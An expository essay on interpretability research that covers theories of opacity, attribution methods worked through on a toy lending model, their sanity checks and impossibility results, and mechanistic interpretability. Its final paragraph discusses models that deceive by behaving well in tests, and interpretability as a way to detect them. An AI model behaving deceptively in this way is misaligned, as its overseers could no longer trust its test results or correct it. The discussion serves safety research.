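# What interpretability research is for: scientific understanding, accountability and the ethics of opacity

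## What makes a system opaque, and what it means to interpret one

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a machine-learning system works, or why it gave a particular output. The word also refers to research that tries to improve this understanding. A machine-learning system is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Lenders, hospitals, courts and employers use such systems to help decide who gets credit, which patients are at risk, who stays in jail and whose job application a person will read. Many people want these systems to be understandable, but for different reasons, and a method that satisfies one of them can be useless to another.

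Neural networks are the hardest systems to understand. A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the results, passes the total through a fixed function and sends the output to the next layer. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs fit the examples. Anyone with a copy of the finished network can print every weight and, with enough time, redo the arithmetic for any input. The philosopher Kathleen Creel argues in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that doing so would let an observer predict how a network classifies a new picture, but not understand why the classification succeeded or how much each unit contributed to it.

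Opacity was a problem before neural networks. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who argued that a computer tracking every molecule in a glass of water would produce only "a mountain of computer tape", and someone would still have to find the turbulence and the temperature in it.

### Opaque to whom?

Humphreys also gave the definition of opacity that later philosophers cite most. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at time t when X does not know, at t, all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process (roughly, those that bear on whether its result deserves belief). It is *essentially* opaque to X when X could not know them all, given X's nature.

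In this definition, the agent, the time and what counts as relevant can all vary while the machine stays the same. The time matters because people learn. To show how relevance can vary, Humphreys gives the example of a step in a mathematical proof that one reader needs to see justified and another finds too trivial to count.

The word "all" makes this definition very demanding. Humphreys thinks that no human can examine and justify every element of the computation behind a simulation, so simulations are essentially opaque to us. Much ordinary software is also opaque by that standard, so the definition does little to identify the systems worth worrying about. A looser definition is more useful for machine learning. It counts a system as opaque to a person who cannot know what they need to know about how it reaches its outputs. What they need to know depends on what they are trying to do.

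In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Hajo Greif points out that writers switch between treating opacity as a property of the system and as the situation of the people who deal with it. If it is a property of the system, only work on the system can reduce it. On the second view, which Greif takes, the same program can be clear to its engineer and opaque to its customer, and the customer's position can improve without any change to the code. He argues that opacity depends partly on what an individual knows and cares about, and partly on limits that all human minds share.

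Greif adds that not knowing how a model operates is different from not knowing what it represents, a distinction he takes from the philosopher Florian Boge. He compares the computational elements of a model to the letters of an alphabet, which carry no meaning until they form words. A bank could trace exactly how one unit in its network responds to every loan application and still not know what fact about borrowers, if any, that unit represents.

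### Three sources of opacity in one credit score

Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), identified three sources of opacity: secrecy, lack of technical skill, and a mismatch between how machine learning computes and how people reason. The mismatch arises because a model optimises over a huge number of dimensions at once, while people think in terms of a few meaningful factors. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* rightly points out that Burrell never defines opacity itself, and identifies the mismatch as a variant of Humphreys's notion of opacity. Her division is valuable mainly because each source needs a different remedy, as credit scoring shows.

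Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reports that the American credit-scoring company FICO trained its models with logistic regression and gave interpretability as a reason. Logistic regression adds up weighted facts about a person,

s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

and turns the total into a probability of repayment,

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

An invented lender's model starts every applicant at b = 1.0, subtracts 0.8 for each late payment and adds 0.3 for each account in good standing. An applicant with two late payments and three good accounts gets s = 1.0 − 1.6 + 0.9 = 0.3, which makes p about 57%. With one fewer late payment, s would be 1.1 and p about 75%.

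Suppose first that the lender keeps the weights as a trade secret. The model is simple, so secrecy is the only thing that keeps the applicant from understanding it. Disclosing the weights to the public, or at least to an auditor, would remedy this, but it could also help borrowers game the score. Lipton notes that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same as before, which raises their score but not their ability to repay.

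Now suppose the lender publishes everything. Most applicants do not know what a logistic function is, so a second document of coefficients will not help them. They need a plain-language explanation, some training, or an adviser who can read the model for them.

Finally, suppose the lender replaces the formula with a neural network that takes in thousands of details from each applicant's bank history. The lender publishes all the weights, and the applicant hires a statistician, who can't say why the application failed either. A simpler model would help, or a method for extracting an explanation from the complicated one. A law that forces disclosure solves the problem of the secret formula but does very little about the published network. Real lenders can have both a secret network and untrained customers, in which case removing one source of opacity leaves the others in place.

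### The algorithm, the code and the run

Creel sets secrecy and lack of training aside and asks what stays opaque to skilled people who have full access. Her answer divides transparency into three forms:

- **Functional transparency** is knowledge of the algorithm, meaning the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs.
- **Structural transparency** is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm.
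- **Run transparency** is knowledge of what happened on one particular occasion, including the hardware and the data.

Machine learning complicates the first of these because it involves two algorithms, one that trains the network and one that the network learns to follow. Engineers generally understand the training algorithm but not the learned one, so Creel says that deep networks lack functional transparency.

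Her examples of the other two come from science. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey implemented the same model with two standard software packages and compared the results. The comparison exposed coding errors that the field had not known about. Many people understood the mathematics that the packages were supposed to perform, but the software lacked structural transparency. Run transparency matters for telescopes carried by balloons, where cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the data. Reading the algorithm and the code would not reveal the problem, since both may be faultless.

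Creel's central claim is that having one of the three forms does not guarantee having another. The invented lender illustrates this. If a clerk has copied someone else's late payments into an applicant's file, the formula and the software are both fine, and only a record of that run, including the data that went into it, would show the applicant what went wrong. Creel makes a similar point about the scores that courts use to predict reoffending. Where police arrest people of one race more readily for the same conduct, a score that relies on past arrests reflects that bias, and a defendant cannot find it by inspecting the algorithm.

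Creel concludes, against Humphreys, that partial transparency is often available and that one form of it can be enough for a given task. Humphreys had suggested in 2004 that scientists should stop insisting on transparency where they cannot have it, and improve their models by trial and error.

### Readable models and explanations after the fact

Lipton observes that researchers who promise interpretability offer one of two quite different things. Some offer a model that people can read directly. Others offer a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's output that a separate method produces after training.

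He finds three senses in which a model might be readable. It is *simulatable* if a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, as with the lender's formula above. It is *decomposable* if each input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning. It has *algorithmic transparency* if people understand the training procedure well enough to prove, for example, that it will always settle on a single solution.

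Lipton argues that simple kinds of model are not always more readable than neural networks. A linear formula with thousands of terms, or a very deep decision tree, may be harder to follow than a compact network. Even a small formula can mislead a reader who takes its weights at face value. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

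A post-hoc explanation may be a sentence of justification written by a second model, a set of similar past cases, or, most commonly, a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to one output. These methods leave the original model unchanged, so they don't reduce its accuracy. Lipton remarks that human beings are interpretable only in this post-hoc sense, since people explain their decisions without any access to the workings of their own brains. Explanations from both people and models can be plausible without being faithful, that is, without matching how the decision was actually made. Lipton compares this to college admissions and hiring, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised discrimination.

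People also use the word "interpretability" for several different aims. Lipton lists trust, clues about cause and effect, confidence that a model will work in new conditions, useful information for a human decision maker, and fairness. All of these reflect a gap between the score that training optimises and what people care about once the system is in use. His best example is a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk, which was correct in the data because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. If doctors had used the model to decide whom to treat first, patients with asthma would have lost the care that lowered their risk, and testing the model's accuracy on the old records would not have revealed the problem.

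Lipton concluded that anyone who claims interpretability should first define it. The field has not really followed this advice. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls the concept ill-defined, and sorts its models by Lipton's three senses of readability. It uses one of these, "algorithmic transparency", to mean an open path from input to output, whereas Lipton meant an understanding of how training behaves.

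### Who asks, and what they want to know

If opacity is relative to a person, it helps to identify the people involved. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes the roles people have around a machine-learning system. In the lender's case, these would include the engineers who built the model, the company that owns it, the clerk who enters applications, the loan officer who acts on the score, the applicant, the past borrowers whose records were used in training, and any outside examiner. One person can hold several roles, and what "interpretable" means to them depends on the role.

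The table puts to the lender the kinds of question that Creel, Lipton and Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, describe.

| Who asks | What they ask |
|---|---|
| Developer | Why does the model make these mistakes, and will it still work on next year's applicants? |
| Operator, such as a loan officer | Should I rely on this score for this applicant, or overrule it? |
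| Regulator | Does the system comply with the law, and what evidence would settle the matter? |
| Decision subject (the applicant) | Why did I get this result, is it mistaken, and how can I challenge it? |
| Scientist | Does the model reveal anything true about why people fail to repay? |
| Citizen | Who is responsible for this system, and what is it doing to people in general? |

Each of these people has a different *explanandum*, the philosophers' term for the thing to be explained. The applicant wants to understand a single decision, the developer wants to understand a general pattern of behaviour, and the citizen may want to know why the system exists at all.

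Some explanations of a system depend on facts outside the model. Mittelstadt reports a classification by the UK Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, that lists six kinds of explanation: the rationale for a decision, who is responsible for the system, the data behind it, fairness, safety and performance, and social impact. A perfect reading of the network would explain much of the rationale, but it would not show who approved the system or who handles complaints. Mittelstadt reserves "transparency" for this kind of institutional information, a third use of the term alongside Creel's and Lipton's.

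The research has at least five competing aims. Some researchers want a science of neural networks, and value knowing how a network works for its own sake. Engineers want tools that find faults, predict failures and make systems safer. Many lawyers and ethicists think decision makers owe an explanation to the people they decide about, as part of being accountable to them. Political critics study the institutions that control who gets to know what, and Ananny and Crawford (2016), in *Seeing without knowing*, ask whether seeing inside a system would ever be enough to hold it to account. Scholars in the humanities study interpretation itself, and treat making sense of a model as closer to reading a text than to taking a measurement.

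## Feature attribution and saliency maps: what they compute and how they have been tested

A feature attribution gives a score to each of a model's inputs. For a loan application, the inputs might be income and savings. For a photograph, they are pixels, and software usually displays the scores over the picture as a heat map, or saliency map. These maps look much the same whichever method produced them, though the methods calculate quite different things.

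A tiny model is enough to show the differences. Suppose a lender scores applicants with

F(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂),

where x₁ is 1 for an applicant with a steady income and 0 for one without, x₂ records savings in the same way, and a score of 1 gets the loan. Either asset is enough, and having both adds nothing. A neural network can compute this rule with a single hidden unit, because min(1, s) equals 1 − ReLU(1 − s). (ReLU, a very common choice for the fixed function in a network's units, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone.) The applicant in this example has both a steady income and savings, so her input is (1, 1) and her score is 1.

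The obvious way to measure a feature's importance is to delete it and see whether the score changes, but this can miss features that matter. Without her savings the applicant would still score F(1, 0) = 1, and without her income she would still score F(0, 1) = 1. Neither feature appears to matter, although an applicant with neither scores 0.

### Gradients

The simplest attribution method takes the gradient, which is the slope of the score with respect to each input:

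attribution to feature i = ∂F/∂xᵢ, measured at x.

A slope of 2 means that a very small increase in the feature raises the score by twice as much. Training a network already involves computing slopes with respect to its weights, so computing them with respect to its inputs takes almost no extra computation.

The applicant's features add up to 2, well past the threshold of 1, above which the score is flat, so her gradient is (0, 0). This correctly shows that a slight change in her income or savings would not move her score, but it is a poor explanation of why she got the loan. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used a function of the same shape to argue against plain gradients. They proposed a condition called sensitivity, which requires a feature to get a nonzero attribution if an input differs from a reference input in only that feature and the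 model's outputs for the two inputs differ. Gradients violate this condition where the model's output is flat, because they are zero there.

The tests described below include three variants of the gradient method. Gradient × input multiplies each feature's gradient by the feature's value. SmoothGrad averages the maps from many copies of the input, each with random noise added, to produce a less speckled map. Guided Backpropagation changes the backward calculation by setting negative gradients to zero at every ReLU unit.

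### Integrated gradients and the baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues' own method, integrated gradients, adds up slopes over a whole journey instead of taking them at the destination. The user first picks a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of whatever the features record. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance each feature travelled:

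IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Programs approximate the integral by averaging over evenly spaced points, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough.

If the baseline is (0, 0), an applicant with nothing, the path runs through the points (α, α), where the features add up to 2α. The score rises with a slope of 1 in each feature until α reaches ½, and after that both slopes are 0. The average slope is ½ and each feature changes by 1, so the attribution is (½, ½).

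The two halves add up to 1, the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's. Integrated gradients always has this property, called completeness. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives the size and sign of an attribution their meaning, since each number is then a share of a known total.

With the baseline (1, 0), an applicant with a steady income and no savings, the path runs through (1, α). The features always add up to at least 1 along this path, so the score stays constant and the attribution is (0, 0). The model and the applicant are the same as before. She scores one point higher than someone with neither income nor savings, and the method splits that point between her two features. But her score is the same as that of someone who has only a steady income, so with this baseline there is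 no difference to split.

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that scores near zero and carries no signal, such as a black image, though they acknowledge that an image of pure noise would also qualify. Lending has no obvious equivalent. The baseline could be an applicant with no income or assets, the lender's average customer, or the last person it turned down. An applicant who receives only the final attribution scores can't tell which baseline the lender used.

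The case for integrated gradients rests on axioms, conditions that any reasonable method should meet. Besides sensitivity and completeness, Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks computing the same function get the same attributions, that a feature the function ignores get zero, that attributions for a weighted sum of two models be the weighted sum of their attributions, and that interchangeable features with equal values get equal credit. They show that, among methods that add up gradients along a single path, only the one using a straight line meets this last condition. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, notes that several different sets of axioms lead to the same formula. It treats this as a point in the method's favour, but adds that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The axioms also do not specify which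 baseline to use.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the earnings of a team among its members. Applied to a model, the calculation starts at the baseline and switches the features to the applicant's values one at a time, recording how much the score changes at each switch. It then averages over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

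In this formula, n is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values.

Two features can be added in only two orders. If income comes first, it raises the score from 0 to 1 and savings then add nothing. If savings come first, they account for the full increase instead. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature ½.

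Integrated gradients gave the same answer only because the example is symmetrical. Suppose the lender measures savings in units and the applicant has three, so that her input is (1, 3). Either asset is still enough on its own, so her Shapley values are still (½, ½). Integrated gradients now gives (¼, ¾), because savings increase three times as much as income before the score flattens. Sundararajan and colleagues found a similar difference in an example of their own and thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

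SHAP is a widely used family of techniques for estimating Shapley values in machine learning. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) describes SHAP as using the training data as its baseline, so it fills in missing features with values from other people's records. If the lender's past applicants are spread evenly over the four combinations of income and savings, their average score is ¾. The applicant's score is only ¼ higher, and SHAP attributes ⅛ to her income and ⅛ to her savings.

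The number of orders grows very quickly with the number of features. A 100 by 100 pixel image has 10,000 features, so programs must sample the orders, and for images they usually block out groups of pixels together. Sundararajan and colleagues also worry that partly replaced inputs may look unlike anything in the network's training data, in which case the scores would reflect its behaviour on meaningless inputs.

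### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) imitates the model near one input with a simpler one. It makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. In symbols it looks for the coefficients w that minimise

Σ_z π(z) × [ F(z) − (w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂) ]²,

usually with a penalty that keeps the coefficients small. Here z is an altered copy and π(z) is its weight. The coefficients are the attributions.

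For the loan score, suppose the copies are the four combinations of having or lacking each asset. With equal weights and no penalty, the best fit is 0.25 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, so the attribution is (½, ½). The fit is imperfect, since it gives the applicant herself a score of 1.25. If each missing asset cuts a copy's weight to a third, the coefficients fall to (¼, ¼). If the copies differ only slightly from the original, they all lie on the flat part and the coefficients are zero. The attribution therefore depends on what the user counts as "near", just as it depends on the baseline in integrated gradients.

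Mittelstadt regards such an imitation as a tool for deriving explanatory statements about the original model, and objects to calling it an explanation. In the loan example, someone using the tool would have to notice that the score of 1.25 is impossible and work out that the true rule has a ceiling.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM is a method for image networks of the convolutional kind, which slide small pattern detectors across a picture. Each detector k produces a grid Aᵏ, called a feature map, showing how strongly its pattern appears at each position. Grad-CAM takes the maps from the last convolutional layer and works out how much each one matters to the score S for a chosen class, by averaging the slope of S over the Z positions in the map:

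αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.

It then adds up the maps with these weights and discards anything negative:

Grad-CAM map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

Suppose a network scoring the class "car" has a wheel detector with weight 2 and a fur detector with weight −1. Where the wheel map is 3 and the fur map is 1, the heat map shows 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. Where they are 0 and 4, the sum is −4, which Grad-CAM replaces with 0. The result is a coarse patch of colour over the regions whose patterns raise the score. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the heat map by a Guided Backpropagation map to recover pixel-level detail. Grad-CAM does not apply to the loan score, which has no feature maps.

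### One applicant, several answers

| Method | Question that the numbers answer | Result at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting one feature | Would the score fall without this feature alone? | (0, 0) |
| Gradient | Would a tiny change in the feature move the score? | (0, 0) |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | How much of her lead over an applicant with nothing built up through each feature? | (½, ½) |
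| Integrated gradients from (1, 0) | How much of her lead over an applicant with only an income built up through each feature? | (0, 0) |
| Shapley values from (0, 0) | How much does the feature add, averaged over all orders? | (½, ½) |
| SHAP with the average applicant as baseline | How much does the feature lift her above the average? | (⅛, ⅛) |
| LIME | How much weight does the feature have in the best linear imitation nearby? | from 0 to ½ each |
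| Grad-CAM | Which regions of an image contain patterns that raise the score? | does not apply |

These calculations are all correct, but none of them shows which rule the lender uses. Suppose a second lender gives half a point for each asset, for a score of (x₁ + x₂)/2, and a third requires both assets, for a score of x₁x₂. From the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients and Shapley values give this applicant (½, ½) under both of these rules too. If she lost her job, however, her score would stay at 1 with the original lender, drop to ½ with the second and drop to 0 with the third. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between features or the logic that a network employs.

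### Randomising the network

Saliency methods are hard to test because nobody knows the correct saliency map for a photograph. One approach is to scramble the pixels that a map highlights and measure how far the model's score drops. But the score may drop only because the scrambled picture looks unnatural.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, got round the problem by destroying what the network had learned. If a map explains a trained network, it should change a great deal once the training is gone. They ran two checks:

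- **Randomising the weights.** They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output end and working down, and compared the new map with the original at every stage. The largest network was Inception v3, a classifier of everyday images, which they randomised in 17 stages. The others were small networks that recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing.
- **Randomising the labels.** They shuffled the labels in the digit and clothing data and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new pictures. The team then compared their maps with maps from properly trained networks.

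Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test, but the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed even after the team had randomised every layer of the network. Those maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, an image filter that marks sharp boundaries and uses no trained model. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird next to the label "bird" can easily assume the outline shows why the network produced that label.

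Integrated gradients gave mixed results. The outline of the bird stayed visible after several stages of randomisation, but when the team compared the maps with their signs kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. The formula explains both results. It multiplies the average slope by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), so with a black baseline every black pixel gets zero whatever the network has learned, and the shape of the picture remains visible.

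Later work gave these methods some support. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the checks and found that every method that leaves the backward calculation unmodified, including integrated gradients, was sensitive to random weights. For integrated gradients on Inception, the rank correlation dropped close to zero once the last layer's weights were randomized. The attribution values therefore contain information about the trained network, but people who judge the heat map by its outline will mostly miss it.

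The checks are now routine. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, notes that methods that fail them had scored well on other measures of quality. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapted them to networks that locate objects within a scene. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the weight check to a new image classifier, found little similarity between the maps before and after randomizing the weights, and took this to suggest that the model uses the highlighted regions. Passing the check can't establish that, because a program that printed random noise generated from the network's weights would also pass. Adebayo and colleagues offered their checks as a way to rule out methods for particular tasks.

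### Disagreement between methods

A practitioner who runs several methods on the same prediction has to decide what to do when the results conflict. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two said they almost always use more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist described a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

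The interviewees mostly ignored the raw numbers, which they thought could not be compared across methods. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Four calculate the share of top features that two explanations have in common, with one counting all shared features and the others counting only those that also match in rank, in sign, or in both. The other two compare how the explanations order a chosen set of features.

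They then compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient methods on four datasets, which covered criminal defendants, German loan applicants, news stories and photographs. On a neural network trained on the defendants' data, which has seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for several defendants. Disagreement was generally worse on the loan data, which has 20 features. On the news stories, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top words. On the photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both scored whole patches of the image (a rank correlation of 0.90), while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had almost no correlation (0.001).

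On the defendants' data, gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but there was little agreement between the two pairs. SmoothGrad averages slopes around the input, so it measures much the same thing as a gradient. Gradient × input multiplies slopes by the feature's value, and integrated gradients multiplies them by the feature's distance from a baseline. The two kinds of method also differ in the loan example, where the gradient gives (0, 0) and integrated gradients gives (½, ½). Much of the disagreement therefore probably arises because the methods measure different things, and does not show that either result is wrong.

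Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to 25 people, about half of them from industry, and asked which they would rely on. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose SHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient × input only 7.0% of the time. Their reasons included the theory behind a method, how recently it was published, whether its result matched their intuition, and the habit of using LIME or SHAP for tabular data. The paper's headline figure is that 86% of responses showed either an arbitrary rule of thumb or no idea how to resolve a conflict. This represents 12 of the 14 participants who said they met such conflicts in their own work.

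*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them more often. It treats explanations as one of several ways to check a model. More agreement would reduce some confusion for practitioners, but agreement between two methods is weak evidence that either is faithful, especially when the model has been trained to make them agree.

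### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues asked whether a user can learn from an attribution how the model behaves near a given input. For example, the user may want to know whether raising an applicant's savings would raise or lower her score, or whether a hospital's watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. They treat such questions as a choice between two hypotheses about how the output varies as a feature j moves within a distance δ of its current value. The user must choose between them using only the attribution.

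Their theorem says that no rule for choosing can guarantee better results than random guessing if four conditions hold:

1. The method is *complete*: its attributions add up to the model's output minus the average output over the baseline.
2. The method is *linear*: whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution that the method would give to its own function alone.
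3. Feature j can take every value in some open interval that contains the whole neighbourhood from xⱼ − δ to xⱼ + δ, and the baseline gives positive probability to values inside that interval but outside the neighbourhood.
4. The class of possible models is rich enough. For each of the two candidate behaviours, it contains every function that follows that behaviour throughout the neighbourhood, whatever the other features are, and is piecewise linear with two pieces outside it.

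Integrated gradients and SHAP meet the first two conditions, and neural networks of moderate size can meet the last. "Guarantee" has a precise meaning here. Specificity is the chance that the user correctly keeps the first hypothesis, sensitivity is the chance that the user correctly switches to the second, and both refer to the least favourable model in the class. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

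A coin flip achieves ½ for each, and no use of the attribution improves on that trade-off.

An example with a single feature shows the idea behind the proof. Suppose two lenders' models both give a score of 0.2 to someone with no savings and 0.7 to an applicant with one unit. The first model's score rises steadily with savings, while the second's rises to 0.9 at half a unit and then falls, perhaps because the model associates large balances with fraud. With zero savings as the baseline, completeness requires both attributions to be 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. Yet saving a little more would help the applicant with the first lender and hurt her with the second. In general, someone can give the attribution any value by changing the model's behaviour far from the applicant's input, without changing its behaviour nearby.

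The theorem does not apply to plain gradients because they are not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a gradient can always be used to determine whether the model is sensitive to a feature within a small enough neighbourhood. Over larger distances, gradients can also fail.

The theorem concerns the worst model in a huge class, and Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that real training might never produce such a model. They tested this possibility on five tabular datasets (one on credit approval) and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They checked two tasks, choosing which way to change a feature and spotting features that the model ignores. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance.

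The theorem shows that these methods can fail to predict what would happen if an input changed, a task their formulas do not describe. Integrated gradients divides the difference between a model's output and its baseline output among the input features, and it does so correctly for both lenders. But people do use attributions to make such predictions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem shows that this inference needs further support.

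Their own remedy is to query the model directly by changing the feature many times and recording the outputs. If a watermark has ten pixels and the model's output cannot change faster than its input, about 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether a 5% change in the pixels can change the output by more than 1%. The test would produce no false positives and would detect over 90% of real effects. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, so the method works for specific questions but not for general exploration.

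*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, argues that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof assumes only the Rashomon property, which means that equally good models can rely on different features. If nearly everyone with a steady income also has savings, a lender could train one model that relies on income and another, just as accurate, that relies on savings. If retraining replaces one model with the other, a faithful ranking will flip. A computer-checked version of the proof guards against errors of logic but can't show how often real models meet the assumption.

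### Attribution for language models

These experiments are mostly of historical interest for current systems. Adebayo and colleagues tested image classifiers, and the text model in the disagreement study only sorted news stories into four topics. The theorem remains more relevant because it requires a rich class of models, and larger networks are richer. However, its proof covers inputs that vary continuously, and Bilodeau and colleagues only remark that it should extend to inputs with many distinct values. Replacing one word with another is also a less natural test than slightly changing a number.

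A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token is a separate output with its own attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a system that translated English into German in 2017. The method traced "Morgen" mostly to "morning" and "und" mostly to "and", which is easy to read and plausible. Doing the same for a chatbot's 500-token answer to a 1,000-token prompt would produce half a million numbers for the prompt alone. Text also has no equivalent of the black image used as a baseline for pictures. Sundararajan and colleagues replaced each word's internal code with zeros, and acknowledged that this corresponds to no valid text.

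Most current language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to set how strongly each token draws on the others. Sundararajan and colleagues warned against reading attention weights as a ready-made attribution, since a word can also influence the output by other routes, and researchers debated the point at length in 2019. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, see that debate as similar to the earlier one about saliency maps.

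Their survey also indicates where research has moved. It covers input attribution in about a page, in a main text of well over a hundred pages. It gives far more space to mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour by identifying the internal parts and causal steps that produce it, and a whole chapter to methods that trace an output back to the training data. Some imbalance is natural in a survey of mechanistic work, but the shift also suits models that write long answers. Knowing which words in a prompt mattered is useful for checking whether a model picked up on the wrong detail, but it shows much less about how the model got from the prompt to its answer.

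### What these methods are good for

Sundararajan and colleagues wanted attributions to help developers debug networks, to extract rules from them, and to help users such as doctors judge a prediction. Their best evidence is for debugging. In a network that predicted the activity of molecules, they noticed that several atoms received identical attributions despite having different neighbours. They then found that the architecture did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. In another network, which sorted questions by the type of answer they call for, they found that the name "charles" pushed the prediction towards the yes-or-no type.

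These successes fit the engineering aim. The attribution showed a developer where to look, and the developer had the access needed to check it. A false lead wastes an afternoon of the developer's time. Scientists can also use attributions to guess which inputs matter, but they need other methods to find out how the network combines them.

Applicants are in a much weaker position. Someone who has been refused a loan wants to know what would have changed the decision. Counterfactual explanations address that question, and completeness doesn't help answer it. She usually can't query the model to check what the lender tells her. The lender can choose among several methods and many baselines, and a calculation done honestly with a convenient baseline could still remove an awkward feature from the explanation, as the baseline (1, 0) did in the income and savings example. If attributions are to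 count as evidence in a dispute, the lender should at least have to disclose the method and the baseline, and an independent examiner should be able to run the model on other inputs.

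## Interpretability as a science of how networks work

Attribution methods do not explain how a network combines its inputs, and some researchers see finding that out as the main purpose of interpretability research. They study a trained network much as a biologist studies a cell, as something that works but that nobody has yet explained.

The comparison with biology comes from the way networks originate. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), likens training to growing a plant or a bacterial colony, where people set the conditions but can't predict the exact structure that emerges. (Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.)

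*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls the study of networks a "strange science". Researchers can measure every unit exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and alter any part, which no biologist can do with a cell. They still have to observe and experiment, because they can have access to every weight without understanding how the network works.

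### Why understanding might come first

Nobody can test a network on every input it might receive. *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) gives the example of CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with the text that accompanied them online. When someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. An airport scanner with the same weakness could be dangerous. Kästner and Crook argue that ordinary reliability testing would not have predicted the apple mistake, and that highlighting the label as important would not explain why CLIP relied on it instead of the fruit. Researchers who studied CLIP's internals found units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Anyone who knows about those units can predict the same mistake for objects that nobody has tried.

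Understanding a model may also stay useful after that model is obsolete. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compares safety techniques that work for unknown reasons to fixing broken software by switching settings until it runs, a fix that could fail at any time. Gao thinks people who know why a technique works are more likely to see which changes in later models would break it.

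The most ambitious argument for interpretability is that it could help detect deception. A deceptive model would behave well in tests, so good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that a model is honest. Amodei compares questioning such a model to asking people whether they are terrorists. Looking inside the model could provide better evidence, but ruling out deception would take a fairly complete picture of how it works. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more. With so much still unidentified, researchers can find a harmful mechanism in the parts they have mapped, but they can't show that there are no others.

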